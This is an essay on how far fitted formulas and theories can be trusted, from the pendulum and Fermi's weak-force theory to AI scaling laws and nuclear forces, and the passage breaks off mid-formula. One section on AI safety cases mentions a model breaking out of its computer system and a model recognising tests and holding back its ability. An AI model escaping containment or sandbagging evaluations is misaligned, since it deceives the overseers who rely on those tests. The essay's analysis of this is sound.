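# Stating where AI scaling laws and safety arguments stop applying

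## What it means for a theory or an argument to have a range of validity

The range of validity of a theory is the set of conditions under which it gives answers within a stated error. Newtonian mechanics predicts the motion of planets and tennis balls very well, but the motion of particles near the speed of light badly. A formula fitted to measurements and a written argument that a machine is safe also have ranges of validity, because they too rest on evidence from some conditions and not from others. Using a rule outside the conditions in which it was tested is called extrapolation. For some theories, physicists can calculate roughly where the theory will start to fail before any experiment shows it. AI developers routinely extrapolate from small models to large ones and from tests to real use, but they seldom have such a calculation. Whether they could borrow the physicists' methods depends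 on what those methods require, which a pendulum can illustrate.

### A formula with a built-in error estimate

Introductory textbooks give the time T that a pendulum takes for one full swing, there and back, as

T = 2π√(L/g)

where L is the pendulum's length and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared. The width of the swing does not appear, although a wide swing in fact takes longer than a narrow one. The omission comes from a shortcut. The exact equation of motion contains sin θ, where θ is the angle from the vertical in radians, and the textbook derivation puts θ in its place, which is nearly right for small angles. Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, credit the best-known correction to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1749 multiplied the simple period by 1 + θ²/16. Here θ stands for the amplitude, the largest angle of the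 swing.

We can estimate the simple formula's error by the size of θ²/16, the first term it leaves out. Adding up many terms of the exact series gives the true error. *Systematic approximations for the period of a finite amplitude pendulum* (Gatland, 2007) derives that series.

| Amplitude | Estimated error, θ²/16 | True error |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| 20° | 0.76% | 0.77% |
| 90° | 15.4% | 18.0% |

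(Both columns are percentages of the simple formula's answer. Lima and Arun report 15.3% at 90° because they divide by the exact period instead.)

At 10 and 20 degrees, the correction gives the error almost perfectly, without any need for the exact answer. At 90 degrees its estimate of 15% is about a seventh too small, but still large enough to serve as a warning. A user can also work from an acceptable error to a limit on the angle. Setting θ²/16 equal to 0.1% gives an amplitude of 7.2°, and setting it equal to 0.5% gives 16.2°. Lima and Arun compare the simple formula with the exact period and find that it passes those two error levels at 7° and 16°. The range of validity therefore depends on the error the user will accept. It also widens when the user keeps more terms. With Bernoulli's factor included, the same two limits rise to 41° and 60°.

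Three terms that physicists use for much harder theories already apply here. The error from keeping only the first few terms of a series is the truncation error. The expansion parameter is a number that is small where the theory works well and whose growth towards 1 signals that it is failing. In Gatland's version of the series,

T/T₀ = 1 + (1/4)x² + (9/64)x⁴ + …, with x = sin(θ/2),

T₀ is the simple period and the expansion parameter is x². This parameter is 0.008 at an amplitude of 10°, 0.03 at 20° and 0.5 at 90°. It reaches 1 at 180°, where the pendulum stands upside down and the period is infinite. A theory's breakdown scale is the point at which it stops giving usable answers. For the series that is 180°, but someone timing the pendulum with a stopwatch will find the simple formula too inaccurate at much smaller angles.

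Gatland also shows how to bound the truncation error without knowing the exact answer. Every term is positive, so cutting the series short underestimates the period. The coefficients shrink from term to term, so treating all the later ones as equal to the last one kept overestimates it. With three terms, the true ratio must lie between 1.071 and 1.074 at 60°, and between 1.160 and 1.195 at 90°.

The pendulum formula is a small example of an effective theory, which describes a system at one scale and leaves out finer detail that has little effect there. Phillips, in *Building light nuclei from neutrons, protons, and pions*, defines an effective theory as a systematic approximation, valid in a specified regime, to some underlying dynamics that may be unknown. His simplest case is the school formula mgh for the energy needed to lift a mass m to a height h. The formula is the first term of a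 series in h/R, where R is the Earth's radius. For a spacecraft 400 kilometres up, h/R is about 0.06 and the series converges quickly. For a satellite in geosynchronous orbit, h/R is about 5.6 and each term is larger than the one before, a sign that the series should not be used there. An infinite answer can be a similar sign. Aristotle's account of falling bodies describes motion through air and water fairly well, but it implies that a body would fall infinitely fast in a vacuum. *Aristotle's Physics* (2013) compares this with the infinities in general relativity and quantum field theory.

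In these examples, a better theory was available to supply the next term. Koberinski explains in *The breakdown of effective field theory in particle physics* that physicists can sometimes estimate where a theory fails without having a better one. The equations of Enrico Fermi's theory of the weak nuclear force, for example, give a close estimate of the energy at which it fails. Such estimates require assumptions about the missing theory, in particular that its constants are neither huge nor tiny.

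Even a good internal estimate of a theory's error covers only the kind of error it was built for. Bernoulli's factor accounts for a pendulum's amplitude but not for air resistance. Lima and Arun found that air resistance had systematically skewed older stopwatch measurements above 35°. Their own experiment needed a heavy lead bob, and a cotton thread because nylon stretched. Adding more terms in θ would not have revealed either problem.

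### Why a good fit says little about what comes next

Many useful curves have no underlying equation to supply a next term. Someone has measurements, finds a formula that passes close to them, and extends it. The standard example of how this goes wrong is growth that starts out exponential and later levels off. Its simplest form is the logistic curve, which follows the equation

y′ = k(1 − y/C)y

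where y is the growing quantity, y′ its rate of growth, k a constant and C the ceiling. While y is far below C the bracket is close to 1, and the solution is nearly a pure exponential. The gap between the two is easy to work out: the logistic curve equals the matching exponential multiplied by 1 − y/C. When growth has reached 5% of the ceiling, the curves therefore differ by 5%, which ordinary scatter in the data can easily hide. A little over four doublings of the exponential later, growth has reached half the ceiling and the exponential is twice too high. At 90% of the ceiling it is ten times too high.

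A fit to early data thus determines the growth rate but barely constrains the ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, give a more extreme example, a family of curves that grow exponentially until they reach half the ceiling and only then slow down. Even unlimited perfect measurements taken below the halfway mark would show only that growth had not yet reached half the ceiling. A forecaster who assumes the logistic equation will still get a precise ceiling from such data, but the precision comes from the assumption. Sandberg and colleagues call this "spurious certainty".

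Forecasters can also err by predicting that growth will level off too early or too low. Since the 1950s they have repeatedly predicted an imminent peak in world oil production, while production went on rising. A July 2020 paper that Sandberg and colleagues cite put the eventual total of COVID-19 infections at 14.12 million, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that. Some of these errors come from the way software fits curves. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, programs that fit an S-shaped curve tend to flatten it as early and as low as their constraints allow.

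A recent example from AI comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that measures an AI's time horizon. This is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that the AI completes with 50% probability. METR found that the horizon had grown exponentially since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (February 2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a levelling curve to the same data and got a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for an exponential. Their curve's turning point was in June 2025, eight months earlier. The comparison favours the levelling curve because it has one more adjustable constant and they fitted it to minimise that error, but the fit was good. The next model's time horizon did not fit the curve, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time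 horizons*, still describe the rise as exponential in data that run to May 2026.

That counts against one ceiling but doesn't rule out higher ones, as Ge and colleagues had in effect conceded when they wrote that data alone could not rule out either alternative. Another reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes of growth to METR's measurements and found that they fit about equally well. The average date for the horizon to reach 125 years of human work was July 2032 under the plain exponential and December 2029 under an accelerating curve, while the levelling curve almost never reached that length.

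### Noise, constants and the wrong formula

A fitted formula can be off in three ways. Suppose a student times a pendulum that always swings out to 20° and uses the simple formula to work out g. The stopwatch readings scatter, which is noise in the data. The student has only so many readings, so the value of g is a little uncertain, which is error in a fitted constant. The formula itself is also wrong by 0.77% at that amplitude. Because the period is inversely proportional to the square root of g, this lowers the student's answer by about 1.5%, to 9.66 instead of 9.81.

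An ordinary confidence interval, the range meant to contain the true value with a given probability, accounts for the noise and the resulting uncertainty in the constant, but it is calculated as if the formula were correct. If the student collects more readings, the interval narrows around 9.66 and eventually excludes the true value of g. The fitted formula still reproduces the student's own timings very well, because the wrong value of g compensates for the formula's error. The error shows only when the amplitude changes. For a swing of 90°, the fitted formula gives a period nearly 15% too short. *Embedded Model Error Representation for Bayesian Model Calibration* (2018) demonstrates the same behaviour in general, with uncertainty bands that shrink as data accumulate and fail to cover the mismatch between model and measurement.

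The statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, treat a measurement as the sum of the formula's prediction, a discrepancy that varies with the conditions, and noise. Inside the range of the data, one can estimate the discrepancy, though it can be hard to tell apart from the effect of badly chosen constants. Outside that range, the data provide little information about it. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) cites work showing that the only way to reduce the bias in the constants is to know the form of the discrepancy beforehand. Bernoulli's term provides that form for the pendulum, but the people who fitted curves to oil production or time horizons had nothing comparable.

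### Scaling laws and safety cases

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts an AI model's loss or test score from its size, the amount of its training data or the computing power spent on it. Loss measures how badly the model predicts data it has not seen, so lower is better. In the usual form, a power law, each tenfold increase in resources cuts the reducible part of the loss by the same fraction. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, stress that this holds only between a plateau, where the model has too little data to do better than guess, and a floor that no amount of data removes. They also stress that the fitted exponent describes one family of models over the interval measured. The uncertainty band on their illustrative forecast widens with distance from the data, and they label it as conditional on the power law and the floor being right.

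*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) works out the cause of the widening for a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the results. With five training runs, each ten times the size of the last, a 1% error in the middle run shifts every forecast by 0.2%. A 1% error in the largest run also changes the line's slope, so it shifts a forecast two tenfold steps beyond that run by 1%, and one five steps beyond it by 1.6%. The calculation covers only error in the fitted constants and does not apply if the curve bends beyond the fifth run.

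A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and railways. The claim might be that a certain AI model cannot break out of the computer system in which it runs. The evidence might be 200 trials in which testers urged the model to break out and it failed every time. The argument would be that a model that fails with encouragement will also fail without it. The assumptions are everything else that must be true, for instance that the testers elicited the model's full ability, that the model did not recognise the trials as tests and hold back, and that the company releases the same model it tested. Two hundred failures in a row put the success rate below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. Like the student's interval for g, that bound accounts for chance variation in the trials but is calculated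 as if the assumptions were true.

Scaling laws and safety arguments are both used outside the conditions in which their evidence was gathered. A company fits a scaling law to cheap training runs to predict the results of an expensive one before paying for it. A safety case uses tests made before release to support a decision about use after release, when the users are different and the tasks are longer. Each new model is also a new condition, because it is trained on different data and is usually more capable. We can measure how much wider a pendulum's new swing is than its earlier ones, but for AI it is often unclear what quantity would correspond to the amplitude. *Is AI Physical?*, an essay on what AI research might take from physics, notes that nobody understands well which scaling laws are universal, and criticizes the field for having too few principled limits against which to check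 its results.

### Four questions for each case

We can compare cases as different as the force between nuclear particles and a company's report on its own models by asking the same four questions about each. We can answer all four for the pendulum.

1. What quantity measures distance from the evidence? The amplitude of the swing.
2. What limit did anyone state? About 7° for an error of 0.1%, and 16° for 0.5%.
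3. On what grounds? The size of the first neglected term, which follows from the exact equation of motion.
4. What gave warning? The growth of that term, visible well before the formula becomes useless.

The levelling curve for AI time horizons gives a much poorer indication of where it stops applying. Distance from the evidence was presumably the time since the last model in the data. Its makers said it was not a rigorous forecast, but they gave no date or horizon up to which it should hold. They supported it with its close fit to the data and a hypothesis about how AI progress works. The warning that the curve might no longer hold came from the next model's score.

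## Fermi's theory of the weak force: a limit computed from inside the theory

A free neutron survives for about fifteen minutes on average, then turns into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino, a nearly massless particle that hardly interacts with anything. This is the simplest case of beta decay, a form of radioactivity caused by the weak nuclear force. Enrico Fermi modelled his 1933–34 theory of beta decay on electromagnetism but left out the particle that carries the force. Two electrons repel each other by exchanging photons, which carry the electromagnetic force, whereas in Fermi's theory the neutron, proton, electron and antineutrino interact directly at a point. *Electroweak Symmetry Breaking in Historical Perspective* (2015) describes the omission as a reasonable first step, because the weak force reaches only about 10⁻¹⁵ centimetres.

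A single constant, G_F, sets the strength of the interaction. *Neutrino Physics* gives its measured value as 1.16637 × 10⁻⁵ GeV⁻². A GeV is roughly the energy contained in the mass of one proton, and particle physicists also use it as a unit of mass.

With some later additions, the theory worked very well. The value of G_F that fits beta decay also gives the right lifetime for the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. In 1958 Richard Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann used the theory to predict that the pion, another short-lived particle, decays into an electron about 1.28 times for every 10,000 times it decays into a muon. *Fundamentals of electroweak theory* (2022) recounts that nobody had yet seen a pion decay into an electron, and that the two men considered the prediction a serious problem for their theory. Later experiments measured 1.23 in 10,000. But the tests of that period all involved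 energies below about 1 GeV, so they did not show how far above that the theory would hold.

### From the constant to a limit

Physicists can use the theory's equations to answer that question by calculating what happens when a neutrino hits an electron at higher and higher energies. The same four-particle interaction governs this collision. The argument has five steps.

1. In quantum theory, the square of a number called an amplitude gives a probability. The simplest calculation counts a single meeting of the four particles, so its amplitude is proportional to G_F.
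2. An amplitude has no units, but G_F has units of one over energy squared. At high energies the only other quantity available is the collision energy E, the total energy of the two particles as measured from their common centre of mass. The amplitude must therefore grow as G_F E².
3. The cross-section, an effective target area that measures how likely the particles are to scatter, works out at G_F²E²/π. Doubling the energy makes scattering four times as likely.
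4. Particles that interact only at a point have to collide head-on. For head-on collisions, Quigg and Shrock (2009), in *Gedanken Worlds without Higgs*, give the amplitude as a₀ = G_F E²/(π√2).
5. The probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1, a requirement that physicists call unitarity. It implies that a₀ cannot exceed 1.

Setting a₀ equal to 1 gives the highest energy at which the formula can make sense:

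E = √(π√2/G_F) ≈ 620 GeV

Calculating this number requires only G_F, which comes from slow radioactive decays, and the rule that probabilities add up to 1. Physicists didn't need an experiment above 1 GeV or any idea of what would replace the theory.

The exact figure depends on conventions. *Fundamentals of electroweak theory* uses an amplitude half as large and gets 870 GeV. *Neutrino Physics* compares cross-sections instead and finds a limit of about 500 GeV per particle, or 1,000 GeV for the collision. Quigg and Shrock mention a stricter unitarity condition, in which the real part of the amplitude may not exceed one half. Applying this condition to the textbook's amplitude brings the limit back down from 870 GeV to 620 GeV. *The Higgs Boson at LHC and the Vacuum Stability* (2015) puts the theory's natural scale lower still, at 1/√G_F, or about 300 GeV. The unitarity calculations therefore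 put the limit somewhere between 600 and 1,000 GeV.

Strictly speaking, this is a limit on the simplest calculation, not on Fermi's theory itself. *Fundamentals of electroweak theory* points out that the exact theory conserves probability by construction, so the impossible result must come from stopping at the first term. The later terms could in principle repair it, but each contains a higher power of G_F E², so near the limit they are all large. They also contain infinities that physicists could remove only by adding an unlimited number of new constants. Nobody can do the full calculation, so for a user of the theory the limit is much the same as a breakdown.

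### The failure came at 80 GeV

In 1983, experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found the W boson, the force carrier that Fermi had left out. Its mass is about 80.4 GeV, roughly an eighth of the 620 GeV limit. The neutrino and the electron exchange a W rather than meeting at a point, and the exchange looks like a point only when the energy is too low to resolve it.

The W explains where Fermi's constant comes from. When particles exchange a W, the amplitude contains the factor g²/(M_W² + Q²), where M_W is the mass of the W, g measures how strongly the W couples to other particles, and Q is the momentum that the W carries across. At low energies Q² is negligible next to M_W², and the factor becomes a constant. Matching that constant to Fermi's theory gives

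G_F/√2 = g²/(8M_W²)

The measured values of G_F and M_W imply that g is about 0.65. At higher energies Q² is no longer negligible, and the W exchange becomes weaker than Fermi's formula implies. *Fundamentals of electroweak theory* calculates the cross-section with a W, and dividing Fermi's result by this cross-section gives 1 + (E/M_W)². The relative error of Fermi's formula is therefore (E/M_W)². The table compares this error with the amplitude a₀, the only sign of trouble that someone who did not know about the W would have.

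| Collision energy | Amplitude a₀, as a share of its maximum | Excess in Fermi's cross-section, (E/M_W)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GeV | 0.0003% | 0.015% |
| 10 GeV | 0.03% | 1.5% |
| 40 GeV | 0.4% | 25% |
| 80.4 GeV | 1.7% | 100% |
| 620 GeV | 100% | about 5,900% |

At 40 GeV the amplitude a₀ was below half a per cent of its maximum, but the formula was already 25% off. For the pendulum, the first neglected term showed when the formula was becoming inaccurate and gave a good estimate of the error. Here the first neglected term is (E/M_W)², which is the theory's real expansion parameter and reaches 1 at the mass of the W. Fermi's theory does not contain M_W, so nobody could calculate this term from G_F alone. The amplitude a₀ also grows as E², but it is about 59 times smaller than (E/M_W)² at every energy.

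### Why low-energy data could not locate the W

The matching formula contains two unknowns, g and M_W, and low-energy experiments measure only their ratio, so a light W with a weak coupling produces the same G_F as a heavy W with a strong one. *On the Validity of the Effective Field Theory Approach* (Contino, Falkowski and colleagues, 2016) works out the two extremes. With g around 0.001, Fermi's theory would have failed just above the mass of the muon, at about 0.1 GeV. With g around 4π, roughly the strongest coupling for which such estimates are meaningful, the W could have been as heavy as 1,500 GeV. The W is also only one of many possible replacements that reduce to Fermi's interaction at low energy, according to *Electroweak Gauge Bosons at Future Electron-Positron Colliders*.

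The consistency bound means that Fermi's simple formula must stop working by about 620 GeV, whatever the cause, though it could fail at a lower energy. The bound is not the highest possible mass for the W, since the upper extreme for that mass is 1.5 TeV. With the strong coupling that such a mass implies, the formula would still have failed by about 620 GeV, because the later terms would have become too large to ignore, and the particle itself would have appeared only at a higher energy.

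To get a closer estimate, one has to assume something about g. If the weak force had the same underlying strength as electromagnetism, whose corresponding constant is about 0.3, the W would have a mass of about 37 GeV. That guess is too low by a factor of two, while the unitarity limit is too high by a factor of almost eight. Either way, the estimate depends on the assumption that Koberinski pointed out, here a guess that g is neither huge nor tiny. (For nuclear forces, physicists can estimate the breakdown scale from data instead.)

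### The same argument for the Higgs boson

Adding a W to Fermi's theory by hand raises the unitarity limit for neutrino–electron collisions to an extremely high energy, but it creates new problems in other collisions. *Electroweak Symmetry Breaking in Historical Perspective* gives the example of an electron and a positron, its antiparticle, turning into a pair of Ws. For this process, the patched theory violates unitarity in a way that no adjustment can fix. Each type of collision has its own limit, so the limit for one can't be used to infer the limits for the others.

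The electroweak theory of the 1960s, which treats the weak force and electromagnetism together, solved these problems by adding the Z boson, an electrically neutral partner of the W, and the Higgs boson, whose mass the theory did not predict. Lee, Quigg and Thacker (1977), in *The Strength of Weak Interactions at Very High Energies*, found a limit on that mass by considering two Ws scattering off each other. Without a Higgs boson, the amplitude grows as E², as in Fermi's theory. The Higgs boson cancels this growth and leaves a constant proportional to G_F M_H², where M_H is its mass. A heavy enough Higgs boson would therefore make the amplitude too large at all high energies.

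For W pairs alone, unitarity requires M_H to be below about 1,230 GeV. But a pair of Ws can also turn into a pair of Zs or a pair of Higgs bosons, and including these possibilities tightens the limit to

M_H = √(8π√2/(3G_F)) ≈ 1,008 GeV

With the stricter unitarity condition the result is 713 GeV, as in *Dark Matter and CP Violation in Some Symmetry-Constrained 3HDMs* (2025).

Lee and colleagues concluded that either a lighter Higgs boson existed or the weak force became strong at around 1 TeV, with many new effects like those of the strong nuclear force at lower energies. They did not rule out a heavier Higgs boson. *Introduction to the Physics of Higgs Bosons* likewise warns that a heavier one would only mean that the usual method of calculation no longer worked. It adds that with no Higgs boson at all, something new would have to appear below about 1.8 TeV.

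This was a weak prediction of the mass. The best lower bound Lee and colleagues could cite was 4.5 GeV, so the permitted range covered a factor of more than 200. The limit was much more useful for deciding what to build, since a collider able to study W scattering at around 1 TeV would find something new in either case. In 2012 the ATLAS and CMS experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) found the Higgs boson, with a mass of 125 GeV. Isidori, Wilsch and Wyler (2023), in *The Standard Model effective field theory at work*, call it the last missing piece of the Standard Model, the current theory of all known particles and every force except gravity.

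The Higgs boson's mass is about an eighth of its bound, and the W's mass is a similar fraction of its own. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they have a common explanation. A particle's mass comes close to a unitarity bound only if its couplings are very strong, and in both cases they were moderate. Quigg and Shrock's analysis implies that with a Higgs boson this light, the weak force stays weak at all energies, so W scattering no longer gives an energy by which something new must appear. The Standard Model still lacks gravity and an explanation of dark matter, and the new particles that many physicists expected at the LHC have not been found.

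### Using only the events a theory can describe

Fermi's theory turned out to be the first part of a series, and physicists now often treat the Standard Model the same way, with later terms that come from undiscovered heavy particles. They write Λ for the mass of those particles and assume that the Standard Model breaks down at that energy scale. Experiments at the LHC measure the constants in front of the later terms or set upper limits on them.

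Protons complicate this work because they are made of smaller particles, and the energy at which two of these collide varies from event to event. If Λ is 2 TeV, a data set may contain many events at 0.5 TeV, where the series is reliable, and a few at 3 TeV, where it is meaningless. The high-energy events often influence the result most, because the effects of the extra terms grow with energy.

Contino and colleagues propose that experimenters publish their limit several times, each time using only events below a different maximum energy M_cut. To apply the result to a particular theory, a reader assumes a value for Λ, picks a fraction κ between 0 and 1 based on how much error is tolerable, and uses the limit published for M_cut = κΛ. Using fewer events gives a weaker limit, but one consistent with the theory's range of validity. The error from the neglected terms is of order κ², so it is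 about 25% for κ = 0.5 and about 1% for κ = 0.1.

Fermi's theory shows that the rule keeps an analysis consistent with an assumed range but does not test whether that range is correct. Suppose a physicist in the 1970s had correctly assumed Λ = 80 GeV and chosen κ = 0.5. The cut would have fallen at 40 GeV, where Fermi's formula is off by 25%. If the physicist had instead taken the unitarity limit of 620 GeV as Λ, the cut would have fallen at 310 GeV, where the formula gives a cross-section about 16 times too large.

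Contino and colleagues compare three hypothetical particles with masses of 1, 2 and 7 TeV and couplings in the same proportion. All three produce identical constants in the first correction to the Standard Model, but the approximation fails at a different energy for each. They therefore want the measurement kept separate from any assumption about Λ. If limits are published for many values of M_cut, readers who disagree about Λ can all use the same data. They also list cases in which κ² is a poor estimate of the error, such as when a symmetry suppresses the first correction but not the second.

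### How the number of terms changes the limit

In Fermi's theory the unitarity limit came from the first term alone. Cohen, Doss and Lu (2021), in *Unitarity Bounds on Effective Field Theories at the LHC*, examined what happens when a theory keeps more terms. They used simplified models in which they knew the full theory, including the mass M of the heavy particle, and could therefore compare the approximation with the truth. In one of these models the approximate amplitude is proportional to

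x + x² + x³ + …, with x = (E/M)²

and for the coupling they chose, unitarity requires the sum to stay below about 12.6 (ignoring the masses of the lighter particles). With one term, the sum reaches this value at E = 3.5M. With two terms the limit drops to 1.8M, with three to 1.4M, and as more terms come in it approaches M itself.

Adding terms widened the range of the pendulum formula because the pendulum's series converges for every swing short of 180°. The series here converges only below E = M, and above that energy each added term makes the answer worse. But each added term also brings the unitarity limit closer to the true breakdown scale, so a limit computed from the first term alone, such as Fermi's 620 GeV, is the least informative.

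In this model, an approximation can also pass the unitarity test and still be wrong. At an energy of twice the heavy particle's mass, x is 4. The one-term approximation gives 4, which is below the limit of 12.6, but the full theory gives −4/3. The approximation overstates the probability of scattering by a factor of nine. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the test as necessary but not sufficient.

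For actual proton collisions, they averaged the test over the energies that occur in a given search. A particle inside a proton seldom carries most of the proton's energy, so very energetic events are rare, and a theory with few terms can pass even when M is well below the collider's full energy. A theory with enough terms fails because the high powers of E outweigh the rarity of these events. Anyone who claims that such a theory is valid at the LHC must therefore specify the mass M, the number of terms and the selection of events.

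This gives some reason to discard less data than a strict energy cut would. Cohen and colleagues accept that removing every event above M gives valid limits, but they think those limits can be artificially conservative. They found that in broad searches with few terms, removing the most energetic events usually made little difference to whether the theory passed the unitarity test.

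## Nuclear forces: estimating the breakdown point from data

Consistency alone put a limit on Fermi's theory that was almost eight times too high. For the force between protons and neutrons, physicists can also use the calculated terms of their theory, which is a series. How quickly those terms shrink helps them estimate where the terms will stop shrinking.

Protons and neutrons (nucleons) consist of quarks. Quantum chromodynamics, the accepted theory of quarks, is very hard to solve at the low energies found inside a nucleus. In the early 1990s Steven Weinberg proposed a substitute, which grew into chiral effective field theory. It keeps the nucleons and the pions, the lightest particles that nucleons exchange, and leaves out heavier ones such as the rho meson. The effects of the heavier particles enter only through constants, which physicists fit to experiments in which nucleons scatter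 off each other. Physicists usually give both mass and momentum in MeV, a thousandth of a GeV. A pion has a mass of about 138 MeV and a rho meson about 775 MeV.

### A series in the momentum

The expansion parameter is

Q = p/Λ_b or m_π/Λ_b, whichever is larger

where p is the momentum of the two nucleons relative to each other, m_π is the mass of the pion and Λ_b is the breakdown scale. Any measurable quantity X, such as the probability of scattering at a given angle, then takes the form

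X = X_ref Σ c_n Qⁿ = X_ref (c₀ + c₂Q² + c₃Q³ + c₄Q⁴ + …)

X_ref sets the overall size and units of the answer, and the c_n are pure numbers. A symmetry removes the Q¹ term, so successive calculations stop at Q⁰, Q², Q³, Q⁴ and Q⁵.

The method depends on the c_n being of order 1. Physicists call this assumption naturalness, and it is like assuming that the W's coupling was neither huge nor tiny. For nuclear forces it is only a plausible guess. The constants in the force may be natural, but calculating a cross-section from the force involves solving an equation that mixes all the powers of Q. Melendez, Wesolowski and Furnstahl (2018) write in *Bayesian truncation errors in chiral effective field theory* that they have no general proof that naturalness still holds after this step, so they test it in each application.

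Suppose Λ_b is 600 MeV and a physicist stops after the Q³ term. The first omitted term is then about Q⁴ times X_ref.

| | p = 200 MeV | p = 400 MeV |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| First omitted term, Q⁴ | 1.2% | 20% |
| All omitted terms, if every c_n is +1 | 1.9% | 59% |

Doubling the momentum makes the first omitted term 16 times larger. That term is also a worse guide to the total error at 400 MeV, because the later terms shrink slowly. To bring the first omitted term below 1%, the physicist would have to keep terms up to Q⁴ at 200 MeV and up to Q¹¹ at 400 MeV, an order far higher than anyone has calculated for this force.

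As with the pendulum, we can work backwards from a tolerable error to a range of validity. If we stop after the Q³ term, the error reaches 1% at a momentum of about 190 MeV and 5% at about 280 MeV. Both limits are well below the breakdown scale, Λ_b, and proportional to it, so their accuracy depends on how well physicists know Λ_b.

### From successive calculations to an error band

Guessing that every coefficient equals 1 is crude when several of them are already known. *Quantifying truncation errors in effective field theory* (Furnstahl, Klco and colleagues, 2015) presents a better method, adapted from one that particle physicists devised for quantum chromodynamics. The method is Bayesian, meaning it starts from an explicit assumption about which values are plausible and updates it with evidence. The paper applies it to calculations of the cross-section for neutrons hitting protons. Evgeny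 Epelbaum, Hermann Krebs and Ulf-G. Meißner, who made those calculations, had put Λ_b at about 600 MeV after inspecting how the errors of their fits grew with energy.

The table covers one case, a 96 MeV neutron beam, for which p is 212 MeV and Q is 0.35. Cross-sections are in millibarns (mb), a unit of area.

| Last term kept | Cross-section | New coefficient | 68% band | 95% band | Change at next step |
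|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q⁰ | 84.8 | 1 | ±17 | ±110 | −9.7 |
| Q² | 75.1 | −0.92 | ±3.8 | ±9.8 | +3.2 |
| Q³ | 78.3 | 0.86 | ±1.2 | ±2.3 | −0.8 |
| Q⁴ | 77.5 | −0.61 | ±0.40 | ±0.67 | +0.5 |
| Q⁵ | 78.0 | 1.07 | ±0.15 | ±0.23 | |

The coefficients come from the differences between successive results. Adding the Q² term lowers the cross-section by 9.7 mb, or 11.4% of the first result. Dividing by Q², which is 0.125, gives c₂ = −0.92. The other coefficients follow in the same way, and all of them are close to 1 in size.

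The next step is to infer how large the unknown coefficients might be. In the simplest version of the method, all the coefficients come from one distribution with an unknown upper limit. After the Q³ term, three coefficients are known, and the largest is 1. If a fourth comes from the same distribution, each of the four is equally likely to be the largest, so the fourth has a 75% chance of being at most 1. The first omitted term therefore has a 75% chance of lying within ±1 × Q⁴ × 84.8 mb, which is ±1.3 mb. The 68% interval is ±1.2 mb, and the 95% interval is ±2.3 mb.

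With only one known coefficient, the same reasoning gives a 95% band more than six times as wide as the 68% band, because one coefficient is poor evidence about the size of the next. Furnstahl and colleagues tried other starting assumptions and found that the choice matters much less once a few coefficients are known. For the first row of the table, the 95% band ranged from about ±29 to ±140 mb depending on the assumption. After the Q³ term, it ranged only from ±2.2 to ±4.2 mb.

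The method can also fail when there are too few coefficients. Melendez and colleagues left c₀ out of the inference because it equals 1 by construction and so gives no information about how the series converges. After the second calculation, c₂ was therefore the only evidence. At a beam energy near 200 MeV, c₂ happens to pass through zero, so the error band shrank to nothing. They fixed this by assuming in advance that the typical size of a coefficient was at least 0.25.

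### Checking the bands against later results

A 68% band should contain the true answer about 68% of the time. Physicists can test this before they know the true answer by checking how often the band from one calculation contains the result of the next.

Furnstahl and colleagues checked 16 predictions, one for each combination of four beam energies and four stages of the calculation. In their published figures, the result from the next stage fell inside the 68% band in 12 cases and inside the 95% band in 15, compared with about 11 and 15 expected. With so few tests, anything from 9 to 13 successes at the 68% level would have been unremarkable, so the check could only have exposed bands that were badly wrong.

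The one result outside its 95% band came at a beam energy of 50 MeV, where c₅ was 3.5. Furnstahl and colleagues attributed this to the way the force had been fitted. Melendez and colleagues later attributed it to the difficulty of choosing Q at this energy, where the momentum is 153 MeV, close to the pion mass, and it is unclear which of the two should determine Q. A small error in Q has little effect on c₂ but a considerable effect on c₅, because calculating c₅ involves dividing by Q⁵.

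Melendez and colleagues extended the test to 17 energies and to quantities that depend on the scattering angle and on the nucleons' spins. The bands remained reliable for the total cross-section. However, the bands after the Q³ term were consistently too narrow for the cross-section at particular angles, and those for some spin measurements were too wide.

The evidence also grew more slowly than the number of points, because the coefficients vary smoothly with energy. Melendez and colleagues estimated by eye that results less than about 80 MeV apart are correlated, so seventeen energies spaced 20 MeV apart amount to perhaps four or five independent tests.

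They also compared the bands with a standard analysis of scattering experiments, and on average the bands contained the experimental values about as often as they should. Epelbaum, Krebs and Meißner had fitted their force to the same analysis, so the comparison shows that the bands are about the right size within the fitted range but is weaker evidence about quantities or energies not used in the fit.

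### A probability distribution for the breakdown scale

So far Λ_b has been an input. The same coefficients can be used to estimate it, because the calculations themselves determine only how large each correction is at a given momentum. Splitting a correction into a coefficient and a power of Q requires a value of Λ_b, and changing that value changes the coefficients. If Λ_b doubles, c₂ becomes 4 times larger and c₅ becomes 32 times larger. This is what happens to the coefficients at 96 MeV:

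| Assumed Λ_b | c₂ | c₃ | c₄ | c₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 MeV | −0.23 | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| 600 MeV | −0.92 | 0.86 | −0.61 | 1.07 |
| 1,200 MeV | −3.7 | 6.9 | −9.8 | 34 |

With 300 MeV the coefficients dwindle, and with 1,200 MeV they grow. Only near 600 MeV are they all about the same size, as naturalness requires. Melendez and colleagues turn this comparison into a probability. For four coefficients at one energy, their formula is

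probability of Λ_b ∝ (1/Λ_b) × Λ_b¹⁴ / (c₂² + c₃² + c₄² + c₅²)²

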